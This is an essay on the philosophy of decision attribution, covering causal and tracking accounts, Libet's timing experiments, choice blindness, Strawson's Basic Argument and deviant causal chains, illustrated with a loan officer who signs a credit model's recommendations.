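# Who Makes a Decision: Causal and Tracking Accounts of Agency and Attribution

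## What a decision is, and what it means to ask who made it

To attribute a decision is to name the person or thing that made it. This is usually easy, because one person weighs the matter, makes up her mind and acts. It gets harder when several parties share the work, as when a minister relies on civil servants or a clerk uses software to sort her files. Two families of philosophical accounts bear on these harder cases. On a causal account, a decision belongs to the party whose mental states or own power produced it in the right way. On a tracking account, it belongs to the party whose reasons or values it follows, and would still follow if they were different. The two accounts usually pick out the same person, but they may not when someone signs what a machine recommended or lets a machine act for her.

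### Decisions, intentions, actions and agents

A woman sees rain outside her window at eight in the morning and wonders whether to cycle to work or take the bus. She thinks about yesterday's wet coat and how often the bus runs late. At some point she settles on taking the bus, and ten minutes later she boards it.

A decision settles an open question about what to do, and it ends in an intention or, where an institution decides, in an authorised outcome. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) sets out the most common view of personal decisions, which it takes from Alfred Mele: to decide is to actively form an intention in a single moment. On this view, her deliberation at the window comes before the decision and is not part of it, and her intention to take the bus does not exist until she decides. Plenty of intentional behaviour involves no decision. The Information Philosopher's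 *Mele Lexicon* gives the example of unlocking your own front door, which you do on purpose but typically without deciding to, because nothing about it was in doubt.

An intention is the commitment that results from a decision. It differs from a strong desire, because the woman can intend to take the bus while still wishing she were cycling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention, all present in the bus journey. At five past eight she has an intention for the future, at the stop she raises her arm with the intention of stopping the bus, and then she boards it intentionally.

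An action is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats as standard the view that every action stems from something intentional, which it traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. If you turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting him is something you did, even though you meant only to turn on the light. So people do more than they decide to do, and a person can be the source of an outcome she never considered.

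An agent is a being with the capacity to act, but how much capacity that takes is disputed. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025) set no single threshold. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, they describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, ranging from representing the environment to acting without outside control. One of the seven is decision-making, which they define as selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion. They see little reason to deny a robotic vacuum cleaner or a sponge larva a modest claim to agency. Their notion of decision-making is much less demanding than Mele's, since it does not mention intentions. Anyone who says that a machine "decided" should therefore say which notion they mean.

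Even the case of the woman at the window raises what Shepherd calls a control problem. Before she decided, she intended only to decide what to do, and that intention did not guide her towards choosing the bus. Galen Strawson responds that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, which people experience as action. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, on which deciding is the automatic end of a deliberation that the agent does control. Shepherd himself thinks that people control what they decide, through skill in deliberating and through attention. If Strawson and Wu are right, one should identify the decider by asking whose deliberation led to the decision, since it makes little sense to look at the instant of decision.

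### Four things "who decided?" can mean

Someone who asks who made a decision may want to know who caused the outcome, whose reasons it expresses, who had the authority to settle the matter, or who is to blame. Each of these questions can have a different answer.

Suppose a contractor cuts down an old oak in a public park. He had an order from the town's parks officer, the only person with the right to issue one. She signs whatever the residents' association asks for, and the association asked for the felling because the oak shaded its tennis courts. If it had asked for the tree to stay, the tree would still be there. A clerk must check the register of protected trees before each order goes out. This time he did not bother, and the oak was on it. The town's rules let the officer rely on the clerk, and neither the association nor the contractor could have known.

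The contractor cut down the tree, the felling expresses the association's reasons, the officer had the authority, and the clerk deserves most or all of the blame. These answers could be refined, since the officer's signature was also a cause, and a stern judge might assign her some blame for signing whatever lands on her desk. But a fuller answer about cause, reasons, authority or blame still leaves the other three questions to settle.

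*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws similar distinctions, starting from a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Being responsible for something may mean being a cause of it, having a role with tasks or duties, being liable to legal sanction, or being morally responsible. Following Gary Watson, the paper divides moral responsibility into being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it. Hart's list doesn't separately cover whose reasons an outcome expresses. Watson's notion of authorship comes closest, and causal and tracking accounts, when applied to decisions, are rival explanations of authorship more than of liability.

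According to *What's my role?* (2024), the general view is that causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The familiar legal example is an employer's liability for what an employee did. Porter and colleagues make causation a condition of legal liability as well, which fits vicarious liability only if the employer's hiring and directing count as causes. The causal and moral questions also have different kinds of answers. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on civilian harm and military AI, reproduces a list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI in which the causal question is which event made another event happen, and the moral question is who is answerable. Since the answer to the causal question is an event, it takes a further argument to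 get from "her signature caused it" to "she caused it".

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The parks officer has formal authority, and the association has real authority. In the paper's model, a superior can choose among several projects, and a subordinate can propose one. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the superior knows, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because at least one project would be a disaster and she can't risk choosing at random. She therefore approves his choice on trust with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she does this 72% of the time, even though she could overrule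 every proposal. Within the model, as long as their interests overlap somewhat, approving his proposal is the best she can do with what she knows. Overload and urgency make such approval more common.

### Causes, interventions and dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* centres on the idea that changing a cause in the right way would change its effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down wouldn't start one, because low air pressure causes both the storm and the drop in the reading.

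The phrase "in the right way" needs explaining. Philosophers and statisticians call the right kind of change an intervention, which means setting one factor from outside, while leaving the rest alone, to see what changes as a result. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spell this out in four conditions.

- The intervention alone fixes the factor, so that the factor's usual causes no longer have any say.
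- The intervention reaches the effect only by way of that factor.
- Nothing that brings about the intervention also influences the effect by another route.
- Other causes of the effect keep the values they had.

An experimenter can easily break these conditions without noticing. If she reads the air pressure and sets the needle to match, her settings will still correlate with storms, even though she moved the needle freely. If a doctor hands out a useless pill, patients may recover because they were given something, not because of the drug. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. The probability of a storm given a low needle, P(storm | needle low), is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. The probability given that someone has set the needle low by an intervention, P(storm | do(needle low)), equals the ordinary probability.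 The size of a causal effect is then the difference between the outcomes under two settings of the factor, in the same circumstances. Since an intervention is itself a kind of cause, this does not define causation in terms of something more basic, but it does let one test a doubtful causal claim using others that are less doubtful.

One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's theory of causation, which is built on this relation. In his theory, when two separate events both happened, the later event depends causally on the earlier one if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. This test requires holding the past fixed while imagining the change, which rules out reasoning that if the barometer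 had not fallen, the pressure must have been high, and so there would have been no storm.

On Lewis's view, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. If the first had never taken aim, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway, so the death does not depend on her taking aim, even though she killed him. Lewis handles this case by tracing the steps in between. The bullet in mid-air depends on her aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because the second assassin has already held back by then. This chain of dependence makes her aim a cause of the death. Porter and colleagues prefer a different test, on which a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. They ask only whether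 something was *a* cause, not which cause mattered most, so their test will usually identify several causes.

Failures to act can also be causes. If a gardener does not water a plant and it dies, the omission is a cause of the death on an interventionist view, because watering the plant would have changed the result. By the same reasoning, the clerk who skipped the register helped cause the felling of the oak. On theories that require a physical process running from cause to effect, neither omission is a cause.

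### The loan officer

A bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve or refuse each loan application. A loan officer sees the recommendation beside the applicant's details and signs the final decision. She may decide against the recommendation, and no loan goes out without her signature.

She has formal authority because the bank gave it to her. Her real authority depends on how often she learns enough to disagree, and with a full queue she is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. Unlike their subordinate, who stands to gain from the project he proposes, a credit model has no stake in the outcome, though the company that built it might. On some files she may not make a decision in Mele's sense. If the recommendation arrives before she has felt any doubt, signing may be like unlocking the front door, something she does on purpose with no open question to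 settle. The bank's decision on the loan still exists, because her signature authorises an outcome.

Her signature is a cause of each approval, and the recommendation may be another. One could test this by changing only the recommendation on a file and seeing whether she signs differently. The result may depend on which change one makes. Suppose she approves because the model recommended approval, but would have approved on her own reading if there had been no recommendation. Removing the recommendation would not change the result, but switching it to "refuse" might. As with the first assassin, the recommendation can have caused an approval that would have happened without it. Blame is a separate matter. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause, but they exclude it from moral responsibility because they hold that it cannot choose to act otherwise.

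On a causal account, the officer made the decision if her own judgement and aims, or her own power to settle the matter, produced the approval in the right way. On a tracking account, she made it if the approval follows her reasons for lending and would have been different if those reasons had been different.

Most of the philosophers behind these accounts developed them to answer other questions. Davidson, who held that reasons explain actions by causing them, wanted to know what makes an event an intentional action. Robert Nozick introduced tracking to explain knowledge, which he described as belief that follows the truth and would change with it. He later applied the idea to action and value in his work on free will. Others came to decisions through responsibility. Shepherd quotes Derk Pereboom's remark that responsibility seems to be a matter of control, and that decisions are what people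 seem to control first of all. These philosophers usually take a human being acting intentionally as their example, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. When critics charge that the causal theory leaves out autonomy and self-control, Mele points out that it was never a theory of those things.

The same reply limits what anyone can conclude from such a theory about the loan case. Davidson's account is about whether an event was a particular person's action. Signing was clearly the loan officer's action, but it is unclear whether the decision was hers, the model's or the bank's. To answer that with a theory of action, one has to add the premise that whatever makes an event someone's action also makes a decision theirs when other parties contributed to it.

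## Being the cause of a decision and being its effect

The woman at the window thought about yesterday's wet coat and decided to take the bus. On the bus, she thinks it was a sensible choice because she can read on the way. If she had forgotten about the coat, she would have cycled and arrived thinking that the exercise had done her good. Her thoughts at the window caused the decision, while her satisfaction on the bus is one of its effects. If a colleague asks why she took the bus, she may give either as her reason.

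We can distinguish a decision's causes from its effects by considering what an intervention on each would change. A person's deliberation causes a decision if changing the deliberation, with everything else left alone, would change the decision. Her approval is an effect of the decision if changing the decision would change the approval, but not vice versa. This test does not seem to come from any single author. It draws on the theory of causation, the debate about free will, and experiments on when people become aware of their intentions and how they explain their choices.

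A person can approve of a decision before it is made without helping to cause it. Jenann Ismael (2007), in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, imagines a newscast in which a weatherman forecasts rain and Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, announces a rise in interest rates. Firing the weatherman would not have prevented the rain, but firing Greenspan would probably have kept rates down. A committee member who always correctly predicts how her colleagues will vote, but never influences them, is in the weatherman's position.

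The test can also miss a real cause, as the case of the two assassins showed. The loan officer may approve a loan because of her own reasoning, even though she would have approved it anyway on the model's recommendation. So before concluding that someone's deliberation had no effect on a decision, one has to check whether something else would otherwise have produced the same decision.

### Awareness that comes after the choice

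A thought that first occurs after a decision cannot have caused it. This is why the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet's experiments on timing attracted so much attention. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movement. The usable data came from five students, each of whom did at least six sessions.

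On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In the 20 series of movements that showed the typical pattern for spontaneous acts, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. When students recalled having planned some of the movements, the gap between the readiness potential and the reported wish grew to about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to initiate even a spontaneous act before the person is aware of any decision.

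Libet and colleagues tested the accuracy of the students' reports by giving faint pulses to the skin at unpredictable moments in separate series. On average, the students placed these pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error moved the wish closer to the movement and widened the gap between the start of the brain activity and the wish. The students also reported moving about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which Libet and colleagues took as a possible sign that they were aware of the brain's outgoing command. A sceptic could take it as a reason to distrust reports about inner events at this timescale, since nobody can check the time of a wish the way they can check the time of a pulse.

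Even if all the timings are right, the wish still came before the movement. The brain process may have caused the wish, which then caused the movement. Or the process may have caused the wish and the movement separately, so that the wish preceded the movement without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. The order of events is the same either way. To find out which is correct, one would have to change only the wish and see whether the hand still moved, which Libet and colleagues did not do.

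They left room for conscious control. Some students reported urges to move that they suppressed, and Libet (1999) argued in *Do We Have Free Will?* that consciousness can veto an act during the last 200 milliseconds. A veto would pass the cause/effect test, because without it the hand would have moved. But if a conscious urge needs an unconscious build-up, a conscious veto presumably would too.

A more damaging criticism concerns what the readiness potential is. It is too faint to see in a single trial, so researchers line up many trials at the moment of movement and average the preceding seconds. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, argued that this procedure can create the appearance of an early start. In their model, brain activity x drifts at random and the person moves when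 it crosses a threshold. Over each small step of time Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to the task. The term kx is a leak that pulls activity back down, and ξ is random noise of size c. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, which is below the threshold, so only a run of upward fluctuations can set off a movement. Averaging the activity before each crossing produces a gradual rise, although nothing special happened when the rise began. Similarly, if one averaged a share price over the hours before each time it rose past 100, the average would climb even if the price had wandered at random.

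Libet and colleagues had considered a random-walk model of this kind, but replied that something would still have to bias the fluctuations when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still have started the act early. In the 2012 model, nothing has to change at that moment, because the weak push is present throughout the trial. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene also tested the model by sometimes playing a click, at a random time, that told participants to move at once. Participants could not prepare for the click, yet a slow drift resembling the readiness potential preceded the fastest responses. On this view, those participants responded quickly because their activity was already near the threshold by chance.

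If crossing the threshold is the decision, the decision comes shortly before the movement, at about the time people report wanting to move. This removes Libet's reason for thinking that the wish comes late, but it does not show that the wish helps cause the movement. Schurger and three colleagues reviewed the later evidence in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (2021) and again doubted that the signal marks an unconscious decision. Some researchers still think the signal is genuine preparation for the act.

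The experiment also covers only a narrow range of decisions. Libet and colleagues said that their evidence did not rule out conscious initiation when people deliberate first. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter*, Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked participants to choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected where real money went, while in others both charities received the same amount either way. The arbitrary choices produced a readiness potential, but the ones with consequences showed little or no sign of it. The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* adds that flexing the wrist was only the last step in a longer action. Libet's students had agreed to take part, travelled to the laboratory and understood the instructions. If they had decided not to take part, they would not have flexed their wrists, so by the cause/effect test that earlier decision caused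 every movement in the data.

### The feeling of having done it

People can also be wrong about whether they caused something. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had each participant share control of a computer mouse with a confederate, who was secretly working for the experimenters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, both people put their fingers on a small table on top of the mouse. They moved a cursor over pictures of objects, stopping from time to time, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop at an object whose name the participant heard before or after the stop. Participants claimed more intention for these forced stops when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it thirty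 seconds before or one second after.

Changing the timing of the word changed how strongly participants felt that they had meant to stop the cursor, but the confederate stopped it either way, so the feeling was not the cause. Wegner proposes that people feel they willed an act when a thought comes just before it, fits it and has no obvious rival as its cause. Nahmias (2005) notes that this explanation applies David Hume's general account of how people perceive causes to their own minds. Wegner concludes that the feeling indicates only that we think we caused an action, not how the action came about.

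That conclusion is only about the feeling. The confederate forced the critical stops, so the participant's thoughts could not have caused them. This kind of trick can show that people sometimes claim an act they did not cause, but it cannot show that their intentions have no effect when nobody is tricking them. Participants also had their own fingers on the board, so some may have meant that they took part in a joint movement, which was true, and not that their thought alone had stopped the cursor.

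### Approval and values that come after the choice

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues changed the apparent outcome of people's choices to see how this affected their approval. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

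Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they later said they had suspected. In the other cases, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted woman had. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave when no swap had occurred. Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

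The swap is an intervention on what the participant believes she decided. Her approval changed when the apparent decision changed, so the apparent decision caused at least some of the approval. She may still have picked the first face because she liked its smile, and nothing in the experiment counts against that. But the experiment does undermine the practice of asking people afterwards why they made a choice and treating their answer as a record of what moved them.

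One objection is that little was at stake. People may not bother to remember which of two strangers they found prettier, or may not want to contradict an experimenter. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) therefore tried the method on moral opinions, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey on a trick clipboard that reversed the wording of some statements after people had marked their agreement. When they discussed their answers, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed statement. So the effect is not confined to trivial choices, though less depends on a survey answer than on choosing a house or a spouse. Politeness may also explain some of the acceptance, since the answers people defended appeared to be in their own handwriting.

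A choice may change someone's values as well as her account of them. In an experiment by Jack Brehm (1956), women rated household goods, chose one of two to keep and then rated everything again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings measure preferences imperfectly, so a woman might give a toaster and a radio the same score although she slightly prefers the toaster. She will then tend to choose the toaster and to rate it higher the second time. Chen and Risen found the same pattern in people who gave both sets of ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused it.

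Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem. They asked participants to choose between two holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed up too briefly to read. Only meaningless symbols had appeared, so the choice could not reflect any preference. Participants' ratings later rose for the destination they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. This is better evidence that choosing can change what a person values.

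A value that results from one choice can still be a cause of the next. If the woman comes to like buses because she took one on Monday, her liking is an effect of Monday's decision and may be a cause of Tuesday's. So anyone applying the test has to specify which decision they mean. But if her values come partly from earlier choices, and those choices came from still earlier values, one may wonder whether she was ever the source of any of them.

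### The objection that everyone is an effect

Galen Strawson thinks this line of questioning has no good stopping point. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), he gives what he calls the Basic Argument, which runs as follows in slightly condensed form.

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her preferences and values.
2. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
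3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. To make a reasoned choice of this kind, she must already have had some principles of choice, P1.
5. She must then be responsible for having P1, which means that she must have chosen P1 as well.
6. She needed earlier principles, P2, to choose P1, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

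The argument does not assume determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If some of a person's character came about by chance, she is no more responsible for the chance events than for her genes. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that people partly shape their own characters through hard choices whose outcomes nothing settles in advance. Strawson asks why someone whose undetermined efforts turn out well isn't merely lucky. Picturing a self that stands apart from her character and chooses among its inclinations doesn't help either, because that self's choices would also result from how it is.

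Strawson accepts that people can change themselves but denies that they can do so in a way that makes them ultimately responsible. By ultimate responsibility he means responsibility strong enough that eternal reward or punishment could conceivably be just. He reports that all but two of his students in fifteen years found the argument convincing.

Most of the argument's opponents reject the second premise. Compatibilists, who think responsibility can coexist with determinism, require only that an act be free of threats, compulsions, post-hypnotic commands and the like. Strawson replies that this is not the responsibility most people believe in. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, answers that some everyday ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. A reply in The New Atlantis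 is that people shape themselves enough to be responsible without creating themselves. For example, a fielder makes a catch without thinking, but only because he worked at it in practice. The reply is also that a self with no inherited starting point would have nothing to choose for or about.

Even if Strawson is right about ultimate responsibility, it does not follow that nobody makes decisions. That conclusion also requires the premise that the source of a decision must itself have no source. The cause/effect test does not support this premise, since every cause mentioned so far is also an effect. For example, Greenspan had reasons for raising rates, but firing him would still have made a difference.

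### A decision with many causes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) disputes the further premise in *The Ultimate Source*. In his example, a man agonises outside a burning orphanage and then runs in to save a child. His parents taught him to help others, and he would not have gone in if they had not. Yudkowsky denies that this makes it their decision. Events have long causal histories, so both the man's upbringing and his decision can have caused him to run in.

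He adds that the man's present state screens off his upbringing. In terms of probability,

P(runs in | present state, upbringing) = P(runs in | present state).

Someone who already knows everything about the man as he stands there cannot predict his decision any better by learning how his parents raised him. If he had reached exactly the same state by another route, he would have done the same thing. His upbringing affects the decision only through who he is now. He is also the only one who weighed up this fire. The people who wrote the comics he read as a boy may have made him braver, but they never considered the orphanage, so they did not make the decision for him.

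Yudkowsky argues that to be the ultimate source of a decision, a person would have to write her whole character and history without any prior influence from them. He calls this Author* control and doubts that even a time machine would provide it. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), he also argues that control requires determinism, at least locally, because nobody could bring about what she wants if her wants had no particular effects. A person is part of the physical world as fingers are part of a hand, so asking whether she or physics caused a decision makes no more sense than asking whether the hand or the fingers picked up a cup. The same reasoning counts against newspaper reports that a person didn't make a decision because her brain did.

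Ismael addresses another source of the worry, the feeling that causes push. People first learn about causation by throwing and shoving things, and they then imagine the early universe shoving them towards whatever they do. But the deterministic laws of Newtonian physics contain no push. Under these laws, later states determine earlier ones just as earlier states determine later ones, and nobody thinks that this evening compels this morning. Also, no one can intervene on the universe as a whole, since nothing lies outside it.

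To someone deliberating, however, her own decisions do work as interventions. Evidence constrains what she can say about the weather, but it can't settle for her what she is about to decide, because whichever answer she gives by deciding will be true. She has to ask what she should do rather than what she will do, and to answer that she needs to know what each option would cause.

These replies answer the claim that earlier causes leave no room for the person, but they help less in explaining which deliberation makes a decision someone's own. Suppose a hypnotist gave the man his courage an hour before the fire. His present state would screen off the hypnotist exactly as it screens off his parents, so screening off cannot explain why manipulation seems to matter when upbringing does not. Any later stage also screens off the earlier ones. The signals in the man's nerves just before his first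 step screen off his deliberation, but nobody would say that the nerves made the decision. Yudkowsky's better reason for picking out the man is that the man worked out what to do about this fire. That reason would not cover someone who adopted a conclusion that another party had worked out for her.

One commenter on *The Ultimate Source* complained that nobody had ever doubted the local control it defends. Strawson could say the same, since he grants that people deliberate and act on the result. Ismael's reply has a different limit, because a decision is a free variable only for the person making it, and only while she is making it. The bank can use the loan officer's past files to forecast what she will sign, as it would forecast anything else. To judge whether the decision was hers, the bank needs an account of how her reasons must lead to her signature for the decision to count as hers,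 and an outside observer must be able to apply that account.

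## Causal accounts: a decision belongs to whatever produced it in the right way

On the most widely held account of how reasons lead to action, a person's reasons must cause her act. The modern form of this account goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus, and philosophers now often regard his view as obviously true.

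### Davidson on acting for a reason

Davidson says that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and believes that her act is of that kind. He calls this attitude a pro attitude. It can be a desire, a moral view, a social convention she accepts or a passing whim. The attitude and the belief together make up her primary reason. He then states two conditions, slightly simplified here:

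1. A primary reason for an act, under a given description, consists of a pro attitude towards acts with a certain property and a belief that the act, under that description, has the property.
2. A primary reason for an act is its cause.

The first condition mentions descriptions because a person can make one movement that both turns on a light and alerts a burglar, yet have a reason only for turning on the light.

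Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help. He might still go to the gym only to see his friends. He would then have a reason that he did not act on, so the first condition is not enough. Davidson argues that for the man to have exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, the desire and the belief must have caused him to exercise.

Davidson's main opponent was A. I. Melden, who thought that a reason explains an act by placing it in a setting that makes sense of it. For example, when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was approaching a turn and knew he ought to signal, we see the movement as signalling. Davidson agrees that reasons redescribe acts in this way. But the driver might have raised his arm to wave to a friend, even while approaching the turn and knowing he ought to signal. The setting gives him a reason to raise his arm, but it doesn't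 establish that he raised it for that reason.

Davidson says that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best case for the causal view is that it alone promises to explain the connection between a reason and an act. So he has not proved that reasons are causes, and another satisfactory explanation of that connection would answer his argument.

He also had to answer arguments that reasons cannot be causes. One was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light and turning it on are connected in meaning. Davidson replies that such connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Another argument was that causes require laws, and nobody knows a law for predicting what people with given reasons will do. But someone who sees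 a rock smash a window knows that the rock broke it, even if they can't predict which blows will break which windows. Davidson thinks there must be a law behind each case of causation, but it need not be stated in terms of reasons or actions and might use the terms of neurology or physics.

A third argument was that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence, but nobody knows causes this way. Davidson accepts that people rarely need evidence about their reasons, but points out that they can be wrong. Suppose you poison Charles, who is in great pain, both to spare him the pain and to get him out of the way. You may sincerely believe you acted out of mercy when you acted from the other motive. Johansson and Hall's participants explained choices they had never made, which suggests that mistakes of this general sort are not rare.

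Davidson was writing about actions, and applying his account to decisions takes a further step. If deciding is an act, it must be intentional under some description, yet the woman at the window had not intended beforehand to decide to take the bus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele thinks her intention to settle the question is enough. Settling it is then intentional, and deciding to take the bus is the same event under another description. On this kind of causal account, a decision is hers if her reasons and her intention to settle the question produced it in the right way.

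### What "the right way" could be

Davidson identified the best-known difficulty with the phrase "in the right way". In a 1973 paper, he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause his grip to loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

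Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a person's reasons cause the act they favour but not in a way that makes it intentional. The same thing could happen to the loan officer. Suppose she wants to clear her queue and knows that approving every file would do it. The temptation alarms her so much that her finger jerks onto the approval key. Her reasons have then caused an approval that she did not decide to give.

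In other cases the chain goes wrong after the person has acted. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a wide margin, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it is much less clear that he killed intentionally. David Armstrong's remedy was to require that events roughly follow the person's plan, which in this case was for the bullet to kill the victim. That may deal with the pig case, but it doesn't help with the climber, because people's plans don't usually cover how their desires will move their hands. Adding a desire to loosen his grip doesn't help either, because that desire could also unnerve him.

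Davidson despaired of spelling out what it means to cause an action "in the right way", and came to think his theory gives only necessary conditions for intentional action. Alvin Goldman thought it was up to science to discover how intentions normally lead to movement. Most later defenders of causal accounts have accepted that they need to give a philosophical answer.

Some causal theorists, including Mele, require the intention to cause the movement directly, not through something like a fit of nerves. But every movement passes through a series of events in the brain and muscles, so they have to say which of these events make the route indirect. Christopher Peacocke's *Holistic Explanation* (1979) explains the difference better, by requiring the details of the movement to depend on the details of the intention. If the climber had let go on purpose, intending to do it slowly, or with the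 left hand first, would have produced a correspondingly different movement, whereas a trembling hand opens the same way whatever he intended.

Peacocke saw that sensitivity of this kind isn't enough. A neurophysiologist might read a patient's intentions and decide each time to stimulate the patient's muscles to match. The movements would depend on the patient's intentions in every detail, but they seem to be the neurophysiologist's doing. Peacocke therefore excluded chains that pass through another person's intention. John Bishop thought that too strict, since the other person might merely repair a link in the patient's own control. In *Natural Agency* (1989) he proposed instead that the movement can still be the patient's if the patient's own brain receives feedback about the movement and corrects it.

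In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt had already drawn the more radical lesson that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it is happening, not because of what came before it. Guiding doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with his speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to correct it. When the pupil of an eye adjusts to changing light, a mechanism in the eye guides it, not the person. We may suppose that the climber could not have steadied his hand, so he was not guiding it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* takes up Frankfurt's idea as an alternative to causal theories, replacing causes with control.

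However, readiness to intervene seems too weak a condition. When a physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm, the patient may be ready and able to pull it away at any moment, but he is not lifting it. The obvious repair is to require that the movement come from the patient's own intention or motor system, but then the theory depends on causes after all. Frankfurt's view also needs a way to tell which mechanisms count as the person, since the eye's reflex and the driver's alertness are both processes inside somebody, but only the driver's alertness is supposed to be her doing something.

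### Velleman's missing agent

David Velleman objected in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) that the causal approach leaves out the agent. In what he calls the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. The person seems to do nothing in this story and is just the place where these events occur. In a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman says the attitudes that cause the act do not "add up to the agent's being involved".

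Melden had complained that if actions had causes, a person would be a helpless victim of what happens inside her. Davidson replied that only some causes have agents behind them, and that when the causes are a person's own reasons, they make her act free and intentional. That is a good reply to someone who thinks every cause needs an agent behind it, but Velleman does not think this. He accepts that a person's part in her action must consist of causal relations among events and states, but thinks Davidson picked states that can cause the action without her taking part.

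Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies harsh. His desires caused the resolution and the resolution caused the quarrel, without any fit of nerves. Still, he may feel that his resentment, rather than he himself, ended the friendship.

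Mele thinks Velleman has misdescribed people who act from motives they would disown. In Mele's view, such a person still takes part in his action, but does so badly. Mele therefore calls the agent "shrinking" rather than "disappearing", the term others use. He also rejects Velleman's plan of finding some attitude to play the agent's role, because desires do not deliberate or decide.

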